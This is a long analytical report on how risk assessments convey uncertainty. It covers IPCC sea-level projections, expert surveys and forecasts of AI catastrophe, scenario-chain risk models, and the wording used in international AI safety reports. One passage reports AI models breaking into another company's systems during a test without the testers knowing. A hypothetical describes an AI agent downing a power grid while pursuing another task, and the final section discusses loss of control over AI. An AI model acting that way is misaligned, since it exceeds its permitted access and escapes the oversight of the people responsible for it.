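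The summary of that report also stated that large changes in the ice sheets "cannot be ruled out", the same phrase that the IPCC used in 2021. The 1995 sentence added that the likelihood was low. By 2021, the IPCC no longer claimed to know that the chance was small, and it gave deep uncertainty about the ice as the reason it could not rule out such changes. A reader who remembers only the shared phrase would miss this change.

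In 2007 the IPCC changed its approach and gave neither a best estimate nor a likely range for total sea-level rise. Researchers had observed changes in the ice sheets that existing models could not explain, and new methods were producing different projections of sea level. The IPCC decided that it could not assess how likely the flow of ice was to speed up, slow down or stay the same. It published the 5th to 95th percentiles of the model results, but described them as the spread of the models, not as a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the actual rise.

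The report estimated that faster ice flow could add up to 17 centimetres to sea level by the end of the century under the highest emissions, but showed this amount separately from its projected range. The table heading in the summary for policymakers stated that the range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The text beside the table said that the upper ends of the ranges would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if the contribution from ice flow grew in step with temperature, and that even larger values were possible. A planner who copied only the figures would have missed these caveats.

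### The argument over consensus

Some commentators called it courageous not to give a likely range that the science could not support, even though users expected one. Others objected that the published range left out only some ice-sheet processes, which would confuse readers about what it covered.

A panel that works by consensus can leave out an extreme outcome even if none of its members thinks it impossible. Suppose ten authors think that rapid ice loss could add half a metre to the sea, and ten think the evidence is too weak to support any figure. They won't agree to print either half a metre or zero, but they can all accept a table that leaves rapid ice loss out. Governments then approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, so a disputed figure that the panel did include could still be removed.

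Anthony Patt argued in 1999 that assessment panels can have strategic reasons to leave out unlikely extreme outcomes. In "The limits of consensus", published in *Science* in 2007, Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty from the IPCC more than they needed consensus.

The main argument for leaving out a speculative number is that it misleads people more than a gap does. Once a figure is in a table, planners can use it in calculations as if it were as reliable as the figures around it. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* reports that the experts who wrote the IPCC's emissions scenarios in 2000 refused to attach probabilities to them, despite pressure to name the most likely one, because they thought this would mislead readers. The review also warns that scientists who claim to know more than they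 do can lose the public's trust.

This is a good argument against printing a single probability for a collapse, but a less convincing one for leaving the collapse out of the total, because anyone who plans for the total is in effect assuming that rapid ice loss will add nothing. Zero is also a speculative number, and few of the authors would have defended it. The illustrative 17 centimetres was a reasonable compromise, since it gave readers a sense of scale without a claim about likelihood. But it covered only one simple case, and the summary warned of larger values without describing any.

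Some readers did use it. British and Dutch experts compared the IPCC's projections, plus the extra ice flow, with their own high-end scenarios. The British assessment of 2009 explained that planners could use such scenarios to prepare for contingencies and decide what to monitor, even without a probability. But these were national teams with their own specialists, and Kopp and colleagues think other users may have planned only for the quantified part of the risk.

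### What regional planners did with the 2013 caveat

IPCC sea-level projections usually reach coastal engineers indirectly. Scientists publish many projections, the IPCC combines them, and national or local panels adapt the result to their own coast. Officials then choose one or a few sea levels to write into building codes and land-use plans. Kopp and colleagues call this a "boundary chain" and argue that figures and tables are the most important part of it, because they are what each group takes from the previous one. They distinguish projections, which estimate how likely different amounts of sea-level rise are, from scenarios, the sea levels planners choose to prepare for.

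In 2013, the IPCC went back to giving likely ranges, but they were easy to misread. Its authors took the range that held the central 90 per cent of the model results and gave it a probability of only about 66 per cent, because they judged that the models understated the real uncertainty. A footnote to the summary table mentioned the adjustment. On the IPCC's scale, however, "likely" means a probability of 66 to 100 per cent. The authors later wrote to *Science* to explain that they meant a chance of roughly one in three that the rise would fall outside the range.

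The same range could therefore have three different probabilities, depending on which part of the report a reader relied on. If the sea is as likely to end up above the range as below it, the authors meant that it had about a 17 per cent chance of rising above the top. A city that took the range for a 90 per cent range and built its sea wall to the upper end would think it had accepted only a 5 per cent risk. Neither figure included the collapse in the caveat.

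Kopp and colleagues checked eight national and regional assessments that relied on the 2013 numbers.

| Assessment | Probability given to the likely range | Did it consider an Antarctic collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2014 | 90% | Yes, and acknowledged the IPCC's caveat |
| Netherlands, 2014 | 90% | Yes, from other sources |
| North Carolina, 2015 | 90% | No |
| Norway, 2015 | 66–100% | Yes, and acknowledged the caveat |
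| Singapore, 2015 | 66–100% | Yes, and acknowledged the caveat |
| Louisiana, 2017 | 66–100% | Yes, from other sources |
| United Kingdom, 2018 | 66% | Yes, and acknowledged the caveat |
| Connecticut, 2019 | 90% | Yes, from other sources |

Only the British team, which included an IPCC author, used the probability the 2013 authors intended. Seven of the eight assessments considered a collapse, but only four acknowledged the caveat about it. Of those four, only Canada's had no IPCC author on its team. The local experts mostly knew that the high end mattered, but often they had not learned this from the IPCC.

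This is good evidence that a caveat can fail to reach readers even when it appears in the chapter, the chapter's main table and the summary table. But a single case cannot show how often this happens in other subjects. Nor can it show that a different layout would have prevented the failure, because nobody gave comparable panels a different version of the report. The sample also leaves out planners who had no expert panel to advise them, and they may have been more likely to miss the caveat. Everyone who wrote the 2023 article has taken part in the IPCC's work, and some also worked on the American assessments it discusses, so they were partly reviewing their own choices.

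American states and cities tried several ways of showing the uncertainty in sea-level projections. California's 2017 assessment gave probabilities up to the 99.5th percentile and placed an extreme scenario without a probability beside them. New York City's panel similarly added a scenario called "Antarctic Rapid Ice Melt". California officials then turned the assessment into guidance by drawing boxes around some of the columns in its table. Projects that could tolerate more risk were to use the 83rd percentile, and only those that could tolerate hardly any were to use the extreme scenario.

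Maryland's panel made the opposite choice in 2018. Its table gave projections that excluded cliff collapse, and the text just below gave the higher range from a model that included it. An early draft had put both in tables, but some authors feared that readers would trust them equally, the same worry about speculative numbers that arose over the 2007 report. The 2013 caveat suggests that the panel's choice had a drawback, since readers often use a table without the accompanying text.

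New Jersey combined several probability distributions in a probability box and described its edges in words, so readers could use the range without knowing what a probability box was. The low end was a sea-level rise with a more than 83 per cent chance of being exceeded, and the high end was a rise with a less than 17 per cent chance of being exceeded.

High-end estimates can also change quickly, as they did in the United States. California and New York City based their extreme scenarios on a US government estimate that the sea could plausibly rise by at most 2.5 metres by 2100. In 2022, the government lowered its highest scenario to 2 metres because of the IPCC's new assessment. An agency that had treated 2.5 metres as a fixed design height might have spent too much, but it would have lost little if it had instead used the figure to check whether a sea wall could be raised later.

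### Two levels of confidence side by side

The IPCC's 2019 report on the ocean and frozen regions clarified the term "likely range", defining it as exactly the 17th to the 83rd percentile. It also advised planners for the first time on how to choose between projections. It said that planners who could easily adjust later might use the likely range, while those responsible for critical infrastructure should also consider rises above its upper end (1.1 metres by 2100 under high emissions) and results from less certain methods such as expert elicitation.

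In 2021, the IPCC changed its sea-level projections. It produced four probability distributions for sea level in 2100, each using a different source for the ice sheets. Two used large comparisons of ice-sheet models, one used the single Antarctic model that included cliff collapse, and one used the survey of ice-sheet experts by Bamber and colleagues. The IPCC combined the first two in a narrow probability box, to which it assigned medium confidence. It assigned low confidence to a wider box covering all four, because the evidence on cliff collapse was limited and scientists disagreed about it.

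Each distribution covers the uncertainty that its authors can quantify, and the differences between the four distributions show the ambiguity. The IPCC called the central range of the narrow box "likely" but assigned no likelihood to the wide one. It printed results from both boxes in the main tables and figures of the chapter and the technical summary, so that anyone who copied a table would see the low-confidence results too.

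Policymakers who read only the summary saw less of this. The summary shows a single dashed curve, labelled a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", that approaches 2 metres of sea-level rise in 2100. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how an outcome could occur. In this one, the world warms strongly, the floating shelves disintegrate early, both kinds of instability begin abruptly around Antarctica, and Greenland also loses ice faster than projected.

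The label is misleading in two ways. The curve follows the highest 83rd percentile in the wide box, so at least one of the four distributions gives a 17 per cent chance of a rise above it, and it is therefore not an upper limit. That chance applies only if emissions are very high, which Kopp and colleagues consider improbable. But they explain that, for the ice, "low-likelihood" means the probability is "not well known", as the IPCC's definition allows.

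The low-confidence projections also leave a gap between low and very high emissions, where the authors found too little research to produce results. Current policies lead to emissions in that gap. The low-emissions results suggest that the instabilities would add fairly little to sea-level rise if countries kept warming to about 2°C, but nobody could say, even with low confidence, what level of emissions would make them a major danger. Planners who expect emissions between the two cases therefore have no low-confidence range to use.

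The 2021 report also showed when the sea might pass set levels between 0.5 and 2 metres, with the low-confidence results included. For the port whose cheap wall fails at 1.5 metres, this is more useful than a range of heights for a given year, because the port can compare the earliest plausible date with the time it needs to build a stronger wall. For the lower levels, the uncertainty was mostly about when the sea would reach them, not whether it would. An online tool from NASA and the IPCC gives both sets of projections for individual stretches of coast, so local planners do not have to rebuild the low-confidence part themselves.

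Kopp and colleagues consider it an open question whether the new presentation works, and one for researchers to study together with the planners who use the reports. They suggest judging the presentation by whether later regional assessments interpret the likely range correctly and consider outcomes well above it.

### The 2025 workshop and the Seventh Assessment

In November 2025, climate scientists met in Paris to agree on terms for events such as the loss of an ice sheet. Many of them were about to start writing the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report. They concluded that "low likelihood" misleads readers into thinking the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it low. They proposed the term "High Impact Potential" instead, for events whose probability is not well known but whose effects would be severe over large areas (WCRP and IPCC).

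The participants also considered "possible" and "plausible", and wanted a word that would not imply any probability. Kent had reserved "possible" for the same purpose 60 years earlier. Their definition covers only events with a poorly known probability, so unlike the old one it excludes severe events with a small but well-established probability, such as an asteroid impact. This is an improvement for readers, because the two kinds of event call for different responses. "High impact potential" could still confuse people who take "potential" to describe the size of the impact, a problem the drafters noticed and tried to avoid through word order.

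Workshop participants recommended storylines when nobody can give a probability, and wanted the IPCC's three working groups to build them together. A shared storyline could follow an ice sheet's collapse from the physical change to its effects on a particular coast and the ways people there could adapt. Participants also warned against relying on the average of many model runs, because a collapse may occur in only one run and not show up in the average.

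Ricarda Winkelmann, who studies ice sheets, told the meeting that the usual statistical warning signs might fail for systems that respond as slowly as ice sheets do. Scientists could instead look for physical precursors, such as periods when enough meltwater collects on an ice shelf to force its cracks open. She also said that events in the coming decades could commit the world to sea-level rise that takes much longer to arrive. A projection that stops at 2100 leaves out most of that rise, even if its authors describe their confidence well.

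Participants in a separate session on explaining such events to the public suggested telling people what scientists know, what is less certain and what they are doing about it, and avoiding abstract stories of doom. The organisers' list of "big unanswered questions" included how to respond when someone asks how likely these events are. Scientists can already partly answer that question for Antarctica, because the methods they trust less give a substantial chance of a sea-level rise near 2 metres if emissions are very high.

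The workshop's proposals are advice from its participants, and the IPCC has neither reviewed nor endorsed them. Chapter authors received a summary at their first meeting, a week after the workshop. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) records that they submitted an early draft of the physical-science volume on 6 February 2026. For the first time, that volume will have a whole chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points. Governments had already agreed on the chapter's title, which includes the words "low-likelihood high impact events".

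## Surveys, forecasts and risk models of AI catastrophe

Most published probabilities of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI come from asking people, because nobody has measurements comparable to those glaciologists have of Antarctic ice. For outcomes that researchers call catastrophic, the answers range from less than 1 in 1,000 to more than 1 in 5. Much of that spread comes from who answered, how the researchers defined the outcome and what form the answers had to take.

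### The Delphi study of June 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds.

The researchers drew up a list of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They invited 826 people this way, and 163 completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or answered appeals in professional networks, so their response rate is unknown. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

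Participants rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Participants did this once assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them.

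The experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe without new measures was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe overall.

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval for the average | Average with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
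| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

With pragmatic measures, environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent.

### What the 10 per cent line can support

The financial threshold for "catastrophic" harm is much easier to reach than the million deaths a reader may picture. Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000, far less than governments use in safety decisions. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Five years at that rate would pass $100 billion. AI plays a part in only some of this crime, but an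 expert who added up losses over the whole period could choose the top level because they expected fraud to grow, without imagining any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

The published figures are means, so a few high answers can raise them a great deal. In a group of 34, if 30 experts said 5 per cent and four said 50 per cent, the mean would be just over 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The confidence intervals in the table show how far the mean might move with a different set of similar participants, not how much the experts disagreed. For false information the interval extends below 10 per cent, so a second panel might not produce the same count of 18.

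The answer form may also have raised the figures. An expert with no clear view who spread the 100 points evenly over five levels would put 20 per cent on catastrophe, and the two highest averages in the study are close to that. This doesn't prove that anyone answered this way, but the researchers could test for the effect by giving another group a form with more levels at the severe end.

Readers cannot add the 18 probabilities together to get the overall chance of a catastrophe, which depends on how the risks are linked. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent if they were independent, but only 10 per cent if the catastrophes always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the joint probability, and they warn that the outcomes are likely to be linked. The categories also overlap, since an AI system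 that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

In a note, Saeri and colleagues describe 10 per cent as a reference level for comparing risks, and their figures as summaries of belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Yet they argue in their discussion that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. Those frameworks require an estimate of the actual risk, so applying them to the panel's average requires evidence that the experts' beliefs are a good guide to that risk, which the study was not designed to provide. The news site IDM repeated the point about intolerable risk in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, but left out the note. It included the definition of catastrophe, but credited the judgement to all 272 experts, although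 no more than 163 rated any one risk.

The comparison between the two scenarios is more reliable than either set of probabilities, because whatever inflates the experts' answers probably inflates both. The same experts lowered their estimate for dangerous capabilities from 21.5 to 12 per cent when they assumed pragmatic measures. However, they may each have imagined different measures, and the risks with the highest initial estimates could fall the most.

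### Surveys of AI researchers

Specialists in AI risk are a small part of the field and may be more worried than other researchers. A survey series that began in 2016 covers the broader group of people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the team wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six such venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the team analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

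The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance. Two people who both answer 10 per cent may fear different outcomes, because the question covers both extinction and futures in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses control of its affairs.

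The median had doubled from 5 per cent in 2023, but this could have happened without a large change of opinion. IFLScience quotes the 2023 results, in which between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents gave more than a 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording. If most people answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, the median jumps from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half answer 10 or higher. IFLScience also mistakenly called the 5 per cent median the mean. The two can differ widely, and in the latest round the median was 10 per cent while the mean was 18.3 per cent.

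The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the results came out.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected to asking researchers for such probabilities at all. They argued that the question treats respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and diverse their views are. In their own survey of AI researchers in summer 2024, they asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 per cent of answers named existential risk, compared with 10.6 per cent for malicious use and 8.8 per cent for misinformation.

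Both results can be right, because a researcher may give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry most about a harm that is already happening. The 3 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4 per cent fell under "alignment and control", and some of those researchers may have had a catastrophe in mind. This survey has its own selection problem, since the team analysed responses from 4,260 of the 99,516 people it invited, or about 4 per cent.

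### Tournaments and forecasting panels

Some researchers prefer to ask "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of forecasting world events, mostly over short periods. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's estimate of a roughly 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI this century. They also cite its finding that experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, a disagreement that is hidden when the 3 per cent figure is quoted alone.

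Neither group's forecasts are clearly more reliable. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, but on questions that resolve within a few years and seldom concern unprecedented events. The experts know more about AI, but may have entered the field because AI worried them.

Since then, the institute has put questions to a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes more than 10 per cent of the people alive to die within five years. The forecasters gave separate answers for a future in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These were the median expert's answers:

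| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold difference, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than 12 times the slow one. Neither row is an overall forecast. If these were the only two futures and were equally likely, the overall figure for 2100 would be 6 per cent. If rapid progress had only a 10 per cent chance, it would be 2.8 per cent. Someone who quotes "10 per cent by 2100" without the condition in effect assumes that rapid progress is certain.

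The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among members of the public. The superforecasters therefore don't give lower estimates than the experts for everything that sounds alarming.

The panel's experts put a quarter of their probability for such an event before 2031, which implies a chance of about 16 per cent by then. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone over nearly the same period, although their threshold was a million deaths rather than 50. Part of the gap arises because the Delphi definition includes damage to democracy and rights, and because its figure is a mean while the panel's is a median. But the two groups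 answered within a year of each other and their estimates are still hard to reconcile, so a report that cited only one would give a false impression of agreement among AI experts.

The gap is wider for deaths on a global scale. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, and note that one tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths. A stricter definition should lower the estimates, but nobody can say how much of the difference it explains unless the same people give estimates under both definitions.

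### How the question changes the answer

Answers also change with the wording of the question, even among similar respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods reports that four wordings of the extinction question gave a median of 5 per cent and a fifth gave 10 per cent. In the 2023 round, up to 51.4 per cent of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment more than a 10 per cent chance when asked about it directly. When asked how good or bad human-level AI would be, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

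That question has been in the series since the start, and the first results are easy to misread. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median probabilities for five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, as 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. These add up to 80 rather than 100 because the median for each outcome can come from a different person. The 5 per cent is a fair summary of the answers for "extremely bad", but the five medians together are not any one respondent's forecast.

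Wording has its largest effect on dates. In the latest round, the researchers saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when all occupations could be automated, they put the even chance at 2098. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the two answers are 56 years apart. Wording made this much difference on a subject the respondents study for a living, so it probably affects their answers about human extinction too.

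Percentages can also make very small risks hard to express. The institute's panel produced a median of 0.08 per cent, so its experts were willing to use fractions, but someone who divides 100 points among five levels may think only in whole points. An expert who believes that a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance then has to write zero or 1 per cent, and the second answer overstates the risk a hundredfold. Asking for odds in the form "1 in X" would remove this obstacle, but it could invite people to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million when they have no evidence that distinguishes them.

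Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' typical answer matches the researchers' latest median, but it is not independent evidence, because models learn from text that includes press coverage of these surveys and may be repeating the published figure. The human answers that Kauk used for comparison ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

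### Scenario chains and Bayesian networks

Surveys report a number without showing how respondents reached it. A causal risk model breaks a scenario into steps and assigns a probability to each, much as the 1975 reactor study did. Cybersecurity analysts already use a simple version, estimating how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does.

The following chain of events is hypothetical and its numbers are invented. Analysts want to estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid causes a catastrophe within five years. For each step in the chain, experts give a best estimate of its probability and a 90 per cent range, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

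| Step | Lower limit | Best estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group attempts the attack | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| An AI system gives the group the help it needs | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| The attack gets past the grid's defences | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| The blackout causes catastrophic harm | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| All four steps | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 150 |

Each estimate is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. Multiplying the upper limits together gives a risk more than 6,500 times as high as multiplying the lower limits. If the experts' errors are unrelated, they are unlikely to be too high on all four steps, or too low on all four, and the 90 per cent range for the whole chain is roughly 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 1,400.

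The errors are probably related, because several steps depend on how good AI systems become at hacking. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence, using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a set of probabilities for each effect given its causes. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI systems become excellent hackers, and the probabilities for the second and third steps are 27 and 11 per cent. In the other, they are 3 and 1 per cent. The averages are 15 and 6 per cent, as in the table.

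But 6 per cent is now too low for the third step. If an AI system has already given the attackers the help they need, the world is probably the one with excellent AI hackers, where the chance of getting past the defences is 10 per cent. The total risk rises to about 1 in 7,400. In the network, the risk is 1 in 3,700 in the future with excellent AI hackers and 1 in 370,000 in the other. If new tests of AI systems raised the probability of the future with excellent hackers from 50 to 90 per cent, the analysts could update the total to about 1 in 4,200.

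Jackson and colleagues see this ability to take in new evidence as one of the main attractions of Bayesian networks. But large networks are hard to compute and need many probabilities, most of which have to come from experts. A network with ten yes-or-no causes of one effect can require 1,024 separate probabilities for that effect alone, and no panel will answer that many questions carefully.

### Missing pathways

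The chain above assumes a human attacker. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI agent causes a catastrophe by bringing down the grid while pursuing some other task. The total risk is then about 1 in 925, which is 13 times the chain's best estimate and above the top of the range for unrelated errors. More careful work on the original four steps would not reveal this missing pathway. Including a missing pathway can only raise the total, so a chain that covers one scenario gives a lower limit on the overall risk, if its own probabilities are right.

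An AI catastrophe could plausibly happen without an attacker. Errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure were among the most common answers when the institute's forecasters considered how an AI-driven disaster might happen. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The researchers running the test had not known, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. A risk model that listed only criminals and hostile states as causes would have left out this kind of incident.

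*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure designed to make such gaps less likely. Assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. They ask how competence or incompetence in each could cause harm. They then trace pathways forwards from the system to society, and backwards from possible harms to the conditions that would allow them.

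Wisakanto and colleagues explain that assessors cannot work from the failure rates of parts, as the reactor engineers did with pumps and valves, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Developers also keep retraining the systems, and a capable system may fail in ways its designers did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to give bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities, and to write down the assumptions behind each band.

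Bands avoid some false precision, but their edges create a little. If each band covers a factor of ten, the chain's estimate of 1 in 12,000 falls between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, while the corrected estimate of 1 in 7,400 falls in the next band up. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, but a reader who sees only the bands could think the risk had risen tenfold.

### Checking the models

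The code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but does not define the term. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what it should mean. They held a workshop with 22 experts and compared two proposals, one that estimates the risk of particular scenarios and one that uses Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk. They leave open how to validate risk models, including how to measure a model's quality and keep track of its assumptions.

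The grid example shows why validation is difficult. Analysts can test whether an AI system helps with an attack, and security teams can stage attacks on a copy of the grid's defences, which gives evidence about the second and third steps. Nobody can stage the fourth step, which affects the total as much as any other, so a model could pass every available test and still be wrong by a factor of ten. Even the steps that can be tested remain uncertain, because testing gives only limited insight into an AI system's hidden risks, as Wisakanto and colleagues warn.

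Analysts can find some kinds of error before a disaster happens. If two teams modelled the same AI scenario independently and their overall estimates differed by a factor of 100, neither team could justify an uncertainty range that spans only a factor of ten.

Forecasting panels can be checked in another way, because some of their questions resolve soon. The institute's experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released the models. Scoring forecasts requires such strict definitions, but a forecaster can understand events well and still lose points because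 of them.

### Whether to publish a number

Critics of the surveys say that publishing a probability makes guesswork look scientific. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing of the AI Impacts question encourages alarming answers. O'Donovan and colleagues add that such forecasts may draw attention away from harms the public already worries about, and that a probability hides diversity of opinion. This last criticism applies most to a median reported alone and less to a full distribution, which shows that some researchers answered zero and others near 100 per cent.

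Numbers also change as people repeat them. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was greater than 10 per cent. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and shortened the period from ten years to about four by writing "this decade". The article itself quoted Hubinger correctly.

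The first argument for publishing numbers is that people supply them anyway. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but also called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes both Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who declines to give a percentage because he expects that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone. Someone who refuses to give a number can therefore think the outcome nearly certain. If a report offers only words, readers may rely on whichever individual they heard last. The Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried also began its answer with "nobody knows", then presented the institute's panel as the best attempt available.

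Survey results support some conclusions better than others. The AI Impacts results are good evidence against the claim that only a few outsiders take extinction seriously, because about half of the respondents gave it, or something as bad, at least a 10 per cent chance. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the true risk is 1 or 20 per cent. A government that used the median in a cost-benefit calculation would need it to be accurate, and nothing in the survey shows that it is. Saeri and colleagues avoid part of this problem by publishing all their data, so readers who doubt an average can check the answers behind it.

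## How AI risk reports word catastrophic outcomes

Surveys and forecasting panels give percentages for the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the two main international assessments of AI mostly describe that risk in words. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February, with technical advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July, written by 40 scientists on a panel that the UN General Assembly had set up the year before.

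The UN panel's report contains no scale of likelihood or confidence. Bengio and colleagues also define none in their chapters on loss of control, biological and chemical risks, and AI capabilities by 2030. They use words such as "likely" and "plausible" there but, unlike the IPCC, don't specify which probabilities these words stand for.

The two reports are not independent. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the first and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the first report's senior advisers also sit on the panel. The panel cites the first report for several of its main claims. If both use the same cautious phrase, that is weaker evidence of scientific agreement than if two separate groups had used it.

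### The evidence dilemma

Both groups start from what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues warn that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. The United Nations panel's summary puts more weight on the second danger, that the evidence will arrive too late to be useful. The United Nations press release (2026) mentions only that danger, so an official who reads nothing else will miss the case against acting too early.

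Whether it is worse to act needlessly or to wait too long depends on how likely the danger is and how soon it could strike. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion disaster. There is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and a year of research would settle the question. Waiting saves the government $1 billion if the danger isn't real, but if it is, the disaster may happen during that year. If a real danger has a 10 per cent chance of striking that year, waiting costs $600 million on average, including the safeguard if it is needed. This is less than the $1 billion cost of acting now. If the chance is 30 per cent, waiting costs $1.6 billion on average, and the government should act at once.

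A government therefore needs at least rough probabilities to resolve the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues write that a clear understanding of AI risks will let institutions respond in proportion to the risks' "severity and likelihood". But they describe only how severe the most extreme risks could be and do not say how likely they are.

Governments can also ease this dilemma by starting with less burdensome steps that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, and deciding on more burdensome ones later.

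### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They treat today's malfunctions separately, along with people gradually coming to rely on AI for too many decisions. Their definition is clear enough for a general discussion but too vague for expert elicitation, because it doesn't specify what counts as "extremely costly".

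They write that expert opinion on the likelihood of such an event "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe it could be. Both views are compatible with the same probability. Someone who gives human extinction a 1 in 1,000 chance could call it implausible. Someone else could accept that figure and still think the risk deserves attention, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of eight billion deaths amounts to eight million expected deaths. Readers can't tell how much of the disagreement is about the probability and how much is about how small a risk is worth worrying about.

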